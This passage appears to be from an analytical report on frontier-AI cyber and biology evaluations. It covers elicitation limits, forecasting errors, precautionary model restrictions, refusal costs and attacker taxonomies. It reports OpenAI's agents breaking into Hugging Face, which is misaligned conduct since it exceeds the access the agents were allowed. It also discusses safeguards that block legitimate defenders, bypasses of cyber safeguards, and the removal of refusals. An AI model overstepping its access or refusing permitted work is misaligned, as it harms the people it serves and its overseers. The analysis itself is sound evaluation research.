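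Many evaluators also see only the model's outputs. Charnock and colleagues describe deeper forms of access, from retraining the model on the evaluator's own data to inspecting its internal workings. They argue that deeper access would reduce both false reassurance and false alarms, since evaluators with more time and information could check a worrying result before reporting it. But an evaluator might leak a company's secrets or misuse a model that has no safeguards, and the developer may change the model so much during a long evaluation that the results no longer apply. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage the security risks with precautions that other industries already use.

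AISI's own tests have limits too, but AISI tells readers that its scores understate what models can do because it used a token limit and a simple scaffold. Readers are therefore much less likely to mistake the scores for a ceiling.

### Forecasts that models outran

AISI has also underestimated how fast models would improve, which is a different error from underestimating a model it has tested. In the earlier notation, poor elicitation makes the result *E* too low for an existing model, and the margin *m* allows for better ways of using that same model later. Neither *E* nor *m* covers next year's model, which will need its own test. A new model can beat a trend even if every earlier test was right.

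In November 2025, AISI estimated that task length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends by a wide margin. Other researchers' figures are broadly similar to the February estimate. Lyptus Research, a firm that studies AI safety, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for offensive cyber tasks since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. METR's data on software tasks imply 4.2 months.

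| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in task length over a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR, software tasks | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

A government that had planned on the November estimate would have expected a fourfold increase to take 16 months, but the February estimate implies a little over nine.

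AISI forecast that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range, but two did. Departures from AISI's curve are not all failed forecasts, because AISI says the curve describes past results and is "not a future prediction".

The next two models after the February estimate were well above its curve. The estimated doubling time had stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, but that check tests how well the curve fits models already measured. Data on long tasks were also limited, because only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more and AISI had timed people on few of them.

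The token limit probably contributed as well. If newer models gain more from a larger budget, a fixed limit lowers their scores most and makes progress look slower than it is. As an invented example, suppose a larger budget multiplies an older model's time horizon by 1.5 and that of a model released a year later by 3. The larger budget then doubles the measured growth over that year, which shortens a doubling time of 4.7 months to 3.4. AISI did find that progress appeared much faster at higher budgets. It also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, so a trend in the average is a poor guide to any one skill.

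Some companies' frameworks depend on this kind of forecast. The companies look for weaker "precursor" abilities that should appear before a dangerous one and leave time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap may be shorter than expected, or that both abilities may arrive together. Models improved faster than both of AISI's estimates implied, which supports their first objection. Two revisions in the same direction are weak evidence of a lasting bias, but they are a reason to plan for progress somewhat faster than the latest trend.

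### Why a higher score doesn't prove that the danger was real

The critics have a good reply to the Naptime result. Glazunov and Brand refuted Bhatt and colleagues' claim about the benchmark but largely agreed with their claim about the real world, writing that these tools still needed substantial progress before they could have a meaningful effect on security researchers' daily work. Much of that work is deciding where to look in a large system, whereas the benchmark always contains a flaw, and the model always reaches it in the same way.

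The Princeton study also does not show that anybody had overlooked a danger. Solving four-fifths of a set of high-school puzzles instead of three-fifths does not make a model a threat to a bank. In the chain *R* ≤ *A* ≤ *E* < *T*, these re-tests show that *A* ≤ *E* was false, because somebody did better at the test task than the first evaluator had. The argument for safety then fails, but its conclusion may still be true. To show that the reassurance was false, a researcher would need evidence that attackers could have done real harm with the model during the period the evaluation covered.

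Evidence that real attackers have exceeded a supposed ceiling is scarce. The nearest case is probably the breach of nine Mexican agencies, in which the attacker used GPT-4.1 despite its poor unaided score on BountyBench. But the attacker also used a second AI tool, and BountyBench's developers had never declared GPT-4.1 safe.

However, a method isn't safe to reuse just because its conclusion happened to be true. With the original method and 20 attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 and GPT-4 Turbo 0.20. With Naptime, they scored 0.21 and 1.00. The original scores barely differed between a model that was poor at these tasks and one that could solve them all. If Meta had kept using the original method, a later and truly dangerous model might also have scored close to 0.2, leading to the same reassuring conclusion.

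## Alarms raised as a precaution, and what they cost

Several times since 2019, developers who doubted their own low scores have restricted a model before anyone had shown that it was dangerous. Those decisions are the main evidence on the critics' last two premises, that readers and policymakers treat a score as the risk itself and that the resulting restrictions do more harm than they prevent.

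### From GPT-2 to the first precautionary ratings

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing fake news, and withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Some researchers approved of the decision, while others called it a publicity stunt. OpenAI released progressively larger versions from May and the full model in November. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that the feared harms never happened, probably in part because alternatives had already become available. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said in 2019 that the staged release wasn't particularly useful because others could easily replicate the work.

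This looks like a false alarm, because anyone could use the full model afterwards and the feared harm still didn't occur. But OpenAI's fears were based on how fluent the text was, and no evaluator had given the model expert tools or a large budget. The episode is therefore poor evidence against tests with full tools and budgets, but better evidence that withholding a model achieves little when other people can soon build the same thing.

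By 2025, companies had set written thresholds, and they usually responded to an alarm by releasing the model with more safeguards. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, after its own trials on acquiring biological weapons showed gains. It said it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not established this. It added filters for a narrow range of questions about weapons of mass destruction and tightened security around the model's parameters.

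OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology but said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cyberattacks, again as a precaution. The company says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since then.

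Customers could still use all three models. In the laboratory trial of summer 2025, novices with leading models did no better on the core tasks, which suggests that the two biology ratings came early for novices. However, neither company had claimed that its model was dangerous. "We cannot rule it out" describes the company's evidence, and a reader who takes it as a finding of danger makes the mistake that the critics' fourth premise describes.

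### A worst-case test that supported a release

Tests with full tools and budgets can also justify fewer restrictions. In August 2025, OpenAI published the parameters of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Filters would be useless once people had copies, so OpenAI had to estimate what attackers could make the model do by retraining it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how it did this.

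The team trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. It practiced tasks related to creating biological threats, with web browsing, and security competition problems. Both retrained versions did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below its High capability level in both fields. Compared with existing open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capability, but it did not substantially advance what was available. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

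The relation *A* ≤ *E* < *T* held here, since even a generous test gave an *E* below the danger level *T*. A less generous test could not have supported the release. Anyone could remove the model's refusals, so a low score with refusals on would have been no evidence of safety. The downside of the precaution was small. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had postponed the release in July to allow more safety tests, and the model came out a few weeks later.

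The weakest step in the argument is *A* ≤ *E*, because OpenAI's researchers could not test methods that people would invent later. Comparing gpt-oss with existing open-weight models partly addresses this problem, because a later technique that improves gpt-oss will probably improve its rivals too, so withholding gpt-oss would have denied attackers little.

### What Anthropic claimed for Mythos Preview

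Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, so that they could fix important software first.

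In one test, models tried to turn flaws in part of the Firefox browser into working exploits. According to The Indian Express' *Mythos shock*, the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, which had found the flaws, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic also said that engineers with no formal security training had asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. In UK AISI's tests, the model solved 73% of expert-level security challenges.

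Several critics objected to the evidence. Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on AI and security, pointed out that Anthropic had offered no independent comparison with other tools, that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model, and that it was unclear how much people had helped it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeated her points and quoted a contact who thought the model sounded overhyped. But he also praised Anthropic's restraint and called for government oversight, according to Financial Express' *Claude Mythos overhyped?*.

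### The case that the fears were overstated

By early May, officials in several countries had met banks to assess the risk, and the White House was considering rules for releasing new models. Many security practitioners were less alarmed. Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) reported on 20 May that some of them thought access to a model like Mythos would not immediately let criminals carry out attacks they couldn't carry out before.

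Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, called Mythos Preview a real technical advance. But he objected that the response went beyond what anyone knew about how its abilities would carry over to real attacks, and he blamed a "communication gap between practitioners and policymakers". Evans accepted the test results, and his testimony directly supports the critics' fourth premise.

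A vulnerability researcher with early access told Reuters that for months, if not years, AI had been finding more flaws than people could handle. The hard part was checking them, deciding which mattered and fixing them without breaking anything. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, said that most threats still didn't rely on AI and that ransomware attacks already took under an hour. By her account, many criminals already had enough of the skill that the tests measured.

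Some of the evidence in the Reuters article supports concern. The same researcher said that, even with a weaker prompt, Mythos Preview found more than earlier models did, which lowers the barrier for unskilled users. Others said the model still needed a lot of computing power and a good scaffold, but one of them, Nick Adam of the financial company State Street, expected that obstacle to disappear quickly. By the end of July, attackers had a free scaffold.

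The best-known test outside the partner companies was on curl, a free data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, says he accepted an offer of access to the model, signed a contract and waited for weeks. Eventually somebody else ran the model on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him the results. The model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but his team accepted only one, which was of low severity. He concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing".

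Stenberg added that this was only one project, and it is unusually well checked. Developers had already used other AI tools to remove many of its easier flaws, leaving less for a new model to find. Its later record complicates his verdict.

| Period in 2026 | Who or what looked | What curl's developers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The eight to ten months up to May | AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security | 200 to 300 bug fixes, including probably a dozen or more vulnerabilities |
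| May | Mythos Preview, one scan | One low-severity vulnerability of five claimed |
| June | AISLE and others | 18 vulnerabilities, six of them credited to AISLE |
| October | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | One high-severity vulnerability |
| November | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | Five low-severity vulnerabilities of 45 claimed |

*Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) reports that one of the flaws fixed in June was 25 years old, so it must already have been in curl when Mythos Preview scanned the code a few weeks earlier. That single disappointing scan therefore did not show the limit of what AI tools could find there, though it did suggest that other companies' tools were at least as useful on this project.

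The October flaw was more serious. According to Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, curl had published only two vulnerabilities rated high since 2021. Its developers brought forward a release to fix the new one. An Anthropic employee found it with the company's scanning service for open-source software. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, says Anthropic doesn't seem to disclose which model the service uses, so nobody outside the company can attribute the discovery to Mythos. He also thinks an attacker would have only a slim chance of using the flaw to take control of a machine and would more likely cause a crash.

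In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier rejected the claim that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. He also complained that almost none of the flaws Mythos Preview found had been fixed, and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release (Schneier 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). An earlier Claude model's progress had impressed him in January, so he was not dismissing AI hacking in general.

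### Palo Alto Networks' contrary judgement

The security company Palo Alto Networks began testing Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement and later added other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. By 13 May, it had used them to scan more than 130 of its own products. Klarich (2026), in *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity*, says the company had not overstated what the models could do. If anything, he thinks they are better than the company first realised.

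That month the company published 26 entries, covering 75 separate issues, in the public catalogue of known flaws. It usually publishes fewer than five. Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the increase as more than sevenfold, while Anthropic says the release included over five times as many patches as usual. The figures are compatible if one counts single flaws and the other counts catalogue entries. However, the security blog flyingpenguin argues that Palo Alto's own list of advisories contradicts its account in at least three ways.

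Even if the count is right, it compares a first full scan of every product with an ordinary month. Curl's experience suggests that a first scan with any good new tool would produce a jump. The company also used several models and found that each caught different flaws, so the result doesn't show what Mythos Preview added. Attackers weren't exploiting any of the flaws at the time. Klarich's firm was a launch partner of Project Glasswing and sells services to companies worried about AI attacks, and Evans's firm sells tools for finding flaws in code, so both have a commercial interest in the issue.

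Klarich estimated that organisations had three to five months before AI-driven exploits became normal, which put the date between mid-August and mid-October. He was about right on when AI agents would spread, since attackers were running them against hundreds of organisations by October. It is less clear that he was right about new exploits being the main danger, because the known campaigns relied mainly on stolen credentials, weak passwords and other old weaknesses.

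Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, tried Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its code repositories and reached a view between the two camps. R&D World reports that the model combined minor flaws into working demonstration attacks. These saved time because staff no longer had to wonder whether a finding was real. Pointing the model at a repository didn't work well on its own, so Cloudflare needed an eight-stage scaffold with about fifty agents running in parallel, plus a separate agent that tried to disprove every finding.

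The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggest. Klarich and Stenberg both say that AI tools have found new examples of familiar problems but no new kinds. Most of the critics quoted here accept that the model was good at finding flaws, but dispute whether it was much better than its rivals and whether criminals could have done much more damage with it. UK AISI's tests provide some independent evidence that it led in carrying out attacks, as opposed to finding flaws. In May, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two.

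Schneier argues that Mythos Preview was no better than other tools. If he is right, withholding it prevented little, but attackers also already had most of the same ability. Stenberg similarly warns that any project that hasn't used AI tools is leaving flaws for attackers to find. Schneier's claim is an argument against restricting that one model, but people sometimes mistake it for evidence that the danger is small.

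### Two months of restriction, then a sudden ban

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, but it soon investigated reports that a small group had gained unauthorised access through a third party's systems, according to Live Science's *Claude Mythos explained*. In June, about two months after the first announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with limits on its use, according to *Anthropic Debuts New "Safe" Mythos AI Model* (Mallett, 2026).

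Days later, on 12 June, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for all customers (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of US export-control powers of this kind.

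Anthropic understood that the government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Bright Defense's *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* traces the concern to a report by Amazon. According to Anthropic, the technique had led the model to find several known software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written support for the concern. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the wider controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, and *Fable’s Return and Fallout* puts the whole interruption at three weeks.

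This is probably the clearest case of a burdensome restriction based on thin public evidence. If Anthropic described the findings accurately, they didn't show that attackers had gained much. But the alarm came from a test with the safeguards on, the more realistic kind that critics ask for, rather than one with full tools and budgets, so making capability tests less generous would not have prevented the ban.

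### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

OpenAI had stronger grounds for its decision on Astra in September 2026. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it found ways to take over a computer through a well-protected browser and to gain full control of a well-protected operating system.

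OpenAI concluded that Astra met its Critical threshold. It had already delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. At launch, it limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. Critics can't attribute all of the delay to a capability rating, because OpenAI also paused certain training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

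The later tests by AISI and Irregular mostly support the alarm, although Irregular judged that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI's threshold refers to "hardened" targets, so whether the rating was exactly right depends on what "hardened" covers. Either way, OpenAI had found working attacks on real software, which is better evidence of danger than a score on a simulated task.

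### Refusals, delays and lost access

The drawbacks of these decisions are easier to list than to measure. In the most awkward example, from July 2026, Hugging Face had to reconstruct an intrusion by OpenAI's agents that involved more than 17,000 actions. Its staff first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the records contained real attack code. They then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own computers and rebuilt the timeline in hours. David Mytton, who heads the security firm Arcjet, recounts this in a commentary for SC Media and argues that defenders need models they control.

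The safeguards could not distinguish a victim from an attacker, since both would submit the same material. In this case the restriction delayed the defenders and would not have stopped a determined attacker for long. Attackers could also switch models, and some moved to more permissive ones when Claude refused. Limits on open-weight models could also hurt defenders, because a rule that kept GLM-5.2 off the market would have removed the responders' alternative.

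Measurements of refusal rates are rare. Anthropic tested an updated prototype of the filters it later used with Claude Opus 4, and found that it raised the refusal rate on a sample of ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points compared with the model alone. That increase is small on average, but the extra refusals may be concentrated among a few people. If biologists sent 2% of all messages and received every extra refusal, an additional 19% of their messages would be refused. Anthropic's figure covers general use and doesn't show how researchers in sensitive fields were affected.

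OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to get round its safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It doesn't report how often Astra refuses legitimate work, but warns that the safeguards will sometimes block such work and will at first cause more friction than it wants. Suppose the safeguards wrongly block 1% of legitimate security requests, and one request in a thousand is malicious. Out of 1,000 requests, they would block about ten legitimate ones and, at the 91.5% refusal rate, an average of 0.9 malicious ones. Even with safeguards that work this well, more than nine in ten blocked requests would come from honest users.

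Refusals can also be inconsistent. Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview refused to write a demonstration attack against live systems, then agreed to the same request after an unrelated change to its environment. Such a safeguard slows down honest users and gives limited protection, because a patient attacker can keep trying.

Astra's staggered release frustrated paying ChatGPT users, and Altman apologised within hours, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. Slow access to defensive tools could matter more than this annoyance. Project Glasswing began with large companies, and Palo Alto Networks set up a wider alliance of consulting and IT services firms. R&D World points out that research organisations were left out, although state-backed hackers often target them.

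But earlier access helps defenders only if they can use it. Stenberg wrote in autumn 2026 that all of curl's main developers were overloaded because AI tools were producing accurate reports faster than they could handle them. They had stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July so they could rest. Giving such a team a stronger model sooner would have lengthened the queue. The shortage of developer time also weakens the case for delaying a release, since a delay protects people only to the extent that somebody fixes the flaws before it ends.

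### Why a prevented harm looks like a false alarm

When a company restricts a model and no attack follows, the model may never have been dangerous, or the restriction may have worked. The lack of an attack alone doesn't show that the alarm was false.

How much the quiet proves depends on how well the restriction works. Let *p* be the probability, before anything happens, that a model is dangerous. Let *h* be the chance that a dangerous model would cause visible harm within a year if released freely, and let *f* be the share of that harm the restriction prevents. After a year without visible harm, the probability that the model was dangerous is

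*p*(1 − *h*(1 − *f*)) / [*p*(1 − *h*(1 − *f*)) + 1 − *p*]

If *p* is 30% and *h* is 80% (both invented values), a quiet year without any restriction (*f* = 0) reduces the probability of danger from 30% to 8%. With a restriction that prevents nine-tenths of the harm, the probability falls only to 28%. An effective precaution therefore prevents most of the attacks that would have shown it was needed, and people who judge it afterwards by the lack of attacks will tend to call it needless.

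Better evidence comes from periods or places that the restriction didn't reach. GPT-2 passed this test after its full release. For Mythos Preview, the comparable period begins when attackers can freely use an equally capable model. AISI's estimate of the delay for open-weight models would put that in the second half of 2026. Even then the result will be hard to interpret, because companies will have spent the months before it fixing flaws. If attacks stay rare, it could be because those companies had a head start or because the original fears were exaggerated.

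### When a restriction is worth its cost

A developer has to decide before such evidence exists. Let *A* now stand for the cost of restricting a harmless model and *M* for the cost of leaving a dangerous one unrestricted, in the same units. If the probability of danger is *p* and a restriction prevents all the harm, then restricting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A* and not restricting has an expected cost of *pM*. Restricting is cheaper when

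*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*)

If a missed danger does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm (*A* = 1 and *M* = 20), the cut-off for restricting a model is a 1/21, or about 5%, chance that it is dangerous. If each model had a 10% chance of being dangerous, a company following this rule would restrict them all, and about nine in ten of those restrictions would be unnecessary. A high share of false alarms therefore doesn't by itself show that a policy is too cautious.

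Substitutes change the answer considerably. If attackers can turn to other models, the restriction prevents only the share *f* of the harm, and its expected cost becomes (1 − *p*)*A* + *p*(1 − *f*)*M*. The condition is then

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *f M*)

If the restriction prevents a tenth of the harm, the cut-off in the same example rises from 5% to 33%.

| Cost of a missed danger, with *A* = 1 | All harm prevented | Half prevented | A tenth prevented |
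|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 29% | 67% |
| 20 | 5% | 9% | 33% |
| 100 | 1% | 2% | 9% |

These figures assume that a restriction costs nothing when the model is dangerous. This favors restrictions, because filters also inconvenience honest users of a dangerous model. If a restriction has the cost *A* whether or not the model is dangerous, the cut-off becomes *A*/(*f M*), which leaves the first figure at 5% but raises the 33% figure to 50%.

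Much of the disagreement about Mythos Preview is about *f*. Palo Alto Networks expected the restriction to give defenders several months, while Schneier's view of the rival models implies that it gave them very little time. The two could agree on the model's test score and the harm a successful attack would do, and still reach opposite conclusions. The type of restriction also matters. A filter that affects a few requests in a thousand can be worthwhile at a much lower probability of danger than an order that takes a model away from every customer, because the filter disrupts customers less.

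The rule also shows when a generous test is worth running. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fifth of new models are dangerous. A generous test flags 95% of the dangerous models and 30% of the harmless ones, while a sparing test flags 40% of the dangerous models and 5% of the harmless ones. A model that the generous test doesn't flag has about a 2% chance of being dangerous, compared with about 14% for one that the sparing test doesn't flag.

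With a cut-off of 5%, a developer that runs only the sparing test would have to restrict every model, whatever the result. If it ran the generous test, it could release 57% of them without restrictions. If substitutes are plentiful and the cut-off is therefore 33%, the sparing test is enough to clear most models, and the generous test flags many harmless ones for little gain.

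## Testing against named levels of attacker

When a model's score on a test with full tools and budget raises concern, the developer can't tell from the score alone which attackers would benefit. One proposal is to keep this maximal-affordance test but add results for several named kinds of attacker, each limited to the tools, money and skill that kind of attacker would have. Readers could then compare a novice's result with a criminal gang's, instead of guessing how far below the maximum each would fall.

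Most companies describe attackers too vaguely for that. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects the wording on attackers from twelve developers' safety policies. Magic gives one of the fullest descriptions, a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. For cyberattacks, Microsoft refers to low-skilled and low-to-medium-skilled actors without defining either. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker at all. With so little detail, an evaluator can't decide whether to count a success in any of five attempts or in any of a hundred.

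Results are also hard to compare when evaluators assume different attackers without stating them. Zhang draws a parallel with ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct, where six agencies' scores correlate at only 0.38 to 0.71, partly because the agencies measure different things.

### Six attributes and 29 tiers

Zhang wrote the taxonomy mainly for developers of open-weight models, as a master's project submitted at Tsinghua University in June 2026. The taxonomy has six attributes, each with four or five tiers. An attacker's profile is one tier, or a range of tiers, for each attribute.

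| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | What it sets in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Prompts a model through existing interfaces | Makes breakthroughs in what models can do | Elicitation effort, from prompts that get round refusals to retraining |
| Prior domain knowledge | Nothing relevant | Intuitive mastery | Which steps the evaluator supplies as hints |
| Organisational capacity | One to four people | 100 or more, with institutional memory | Number of sessions and division of labour |
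| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities | Software and equipment provided |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Budget |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months | Length of the test, including time to learn the set-up |

The evaluator supplies only what the attacker in the profile would already know, which helps with the dispute over hints.

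Zhang takes the boundaries for money and time from records of past attacks. Of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000 in 2026 dollars. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. The time tiers are less consistent because the terrorism data measure planning before an attack, while the cyber data measure how long intruders stay undetected after breaking in. Zhang acknowledges this and treats both as rough proxies.

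Two examples show how attacker profiles would change a test. The first is a radicalised microbiologist with graduate training who works alone for several months, with less than $1,000 and access to a shared university laboratory. Zhang suggests recruiting participants with real expertise and testing whether a model helps them plan, because quiz questions would mostly cover what this attacker already knows. The second is a group of five criminals who have more money and better AI skills but know little about their target and want a result within a week. For them, Zhang would test whether a model speeds up research on the target over several continuous sessions. An evaluator who called both attackers "moderately capable" might use the same test for each.

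The scheme is still a proposal. Zhang reports no evaluation that used it and no test of whether two people would assign the same attacker to the same tiers. The examples suggest they might not. The microbiologist has little experience of AI beyond consumer chatbots, which fits the lowest tier of technical sophistication, but Zhang chose the second tier, which is for people who run their own models. The criminals rent their infrastructure, but Zhang put them in the tier for attackers who own and control it.

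The money tiers are also hard to convert into test budgets because token prices vary by model. At UK AISI's prices for its cyber ranges, $1,000 buys about 1.2 billion tokens with Claude Opus 4.6 but 84 billion with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An evaluator would have to specify the model and the token budget as well as the dollars.

### RAND's levels and NIST's guidance

RAND introduced a simpler scale in 2024, in a report on protecting model parameters from theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same five levels of operational capacity. Each level describes the most that an operation of that kind could bring to one attack.

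| Level | People | Time | Budget | Starting resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Amateur | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| 2: Professional, opportunistic | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| 3: Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure; an insider has less, but has access |
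| 4: Standard state operation | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers |
| 5: Top-priority state operation | 1,000 leading specialists | Years | $1 billion | Access and infrastructure built over decades |

An evaluator can choose among RAND's five levels far more easily than among the 12,500 combinations that Zhang's tiers allow (5⁵ × 4). But nearly all the resources increase together from one RAND level to the next, so none of the levels fits the microbiologist, who has expertise and time but hardly any money. RAND also designed the levels for defenders. It grouped insiders with crime syndicates because protecting against either takes a similar investment, although a test would have to treat them very differently.

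The budgets can be misleading at the state levels. In its original report, RAND points out that states reuse the tools they develop, so one more attack costs them much less than the full price of the capability. An evaluator who budgets a simulated state team for only the marginal cost of one operation would therefore have to supply the existing tools too. The experts RAND consulted also agreed less about what states can do than about what amateurs and criminals can do, so a state profile involves more guesswork than the others.

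The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives organisations more freedom to define their own security requirements. RAND cites NIST's Cybersecurity Framework as an example of a general move away from fixed security levels. Organisations can then fit security more easily to their own circumstances, but different companies can reach wildly different views of what they need. RAND considers that reasonable when a company mainly bears its own losses, but a problem when the harm falls on society. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is similarly general. It calls for structured measurement of risk, as *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes, but it doesn't supply a scale of attackers.

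Jin and colleagues tested twelve models on chemical and biological topics with one named attacker in mind. This person has general scientific literacy but no special expertise or laboratory, and can send repeated requests to a commercial model. The study separately reported each model's knowledge, its resistance to pressure to give harmful answers, and how usable those answers were when it complied. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance, which a test with safeguards off would not have shown.

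The test still provided more help than this attacker would have, because an automated red team drew on material that experts had prepared. On a 100-point scale, the automated grader also scored the models' resistance about 24 points higher than three human experts did, and the harmfulness of their answers about 18 points higher. Jin and colleagues therefore use the scores only to rank models. Filters outside the models blocked some requests, so the results wouldn't apply to someone running a copy without those filters.

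### From benchmark scores to yearly losses

Quantitative risk models estimate how much damage each kind of attacker would do. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. The scenarios use RAND's levels and range from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. In each one, the expected loss per year is

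*N* × *k* × *p* × *H*

where *N* is the number of attackers, *k* the attempts each makes in a year, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *H* the damage from a success. To get *p*, the team splits an attack into the steps it can't do without and multiplies the chances of getting through each, given success at the one before.

The expected loss is the product of four factors, so if AI raises each by 20%, the expected loss roughly doubles (1.2⁴ = 2.07). Errors also multiply, so an analyst who sets every factor at twice its true value will get an expected loss 16 times too high.

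Murray and colleagues first estimated the losses without AI from records of past incidents. They then measured a model's ability by the hardest task it could solve on one of two benchmarks, BountyBench or Cybench (40 tasks from hacking competitions). Experts estimated how a model of that ability would change each factor, and a simulation combined their estimates into a range of possible losses.

No measurement links solving a competition task to, say, the number of ransomware gangs, so this step depends on judgement. For ransomware attacks on small businesses, nine cybersecurity experts gave two rounds of estimates, with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five different experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. When the team also ran the simulated experts on the small-business scenario, they predicted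 much smaller increases in risk than the human experts had, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

With the best benchmark results of October 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most for amateur phishing. Neither benchmark tests phishing, so that estimate is based on the simulated experts' reasoning about personalised emails. Lukošiūtė and Swanda looked for a surge in phishing in 2023 and found none. Models have improved since then, but a predicted increase like this needs checking against actual attacks. The estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those used for the world without AI.

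Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They publish them so that other experts can see which assumption they dispute. Some sceptics of cyber evaluations have taken part in this work. Swanda co-wrote the study, and its companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, lists Lukošiūtė among the advisers and reviewers in its acknowledgments.

The models also assume that every attacker has complete access to the AI's dangerous capabilities. In them, an amateur and a state differ in their own skills and targets, but neither faces working safeguards. Tests against named levels of attacker could instead measure how much access each level gets.

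### One score and three conclusions

Suppose a developer offers a model as a public chatbot and is deciding whether to publish its parameters as well. In a maximal-affordance test, the model runs without safeguards and has custom tools, expert help and an account inside a simulated company network. It reaches its goal in 80% of attempts. The evaluator then tests three kinds of attacker on the same network. "Without the model" means with the best alternative each attacker could get. All the figures are invented.

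| | Novice | Criminal group | State team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Public chatbot, safeguards on | Open-weight copy, refusals removed | Open-weight copy, trained further |
| Tools | Chat window | Free scaffold | Custom tools |
| Budget per attempt | $20 | $500 | $50,000 |
| Skill | No security training | Experienced intruders | Experts in intrusion and AI |
| Starting position | Outside the network | A stolen employee login | Outside, with a secret software flaw |
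| Success without the model | 0% | 4% | 70% |
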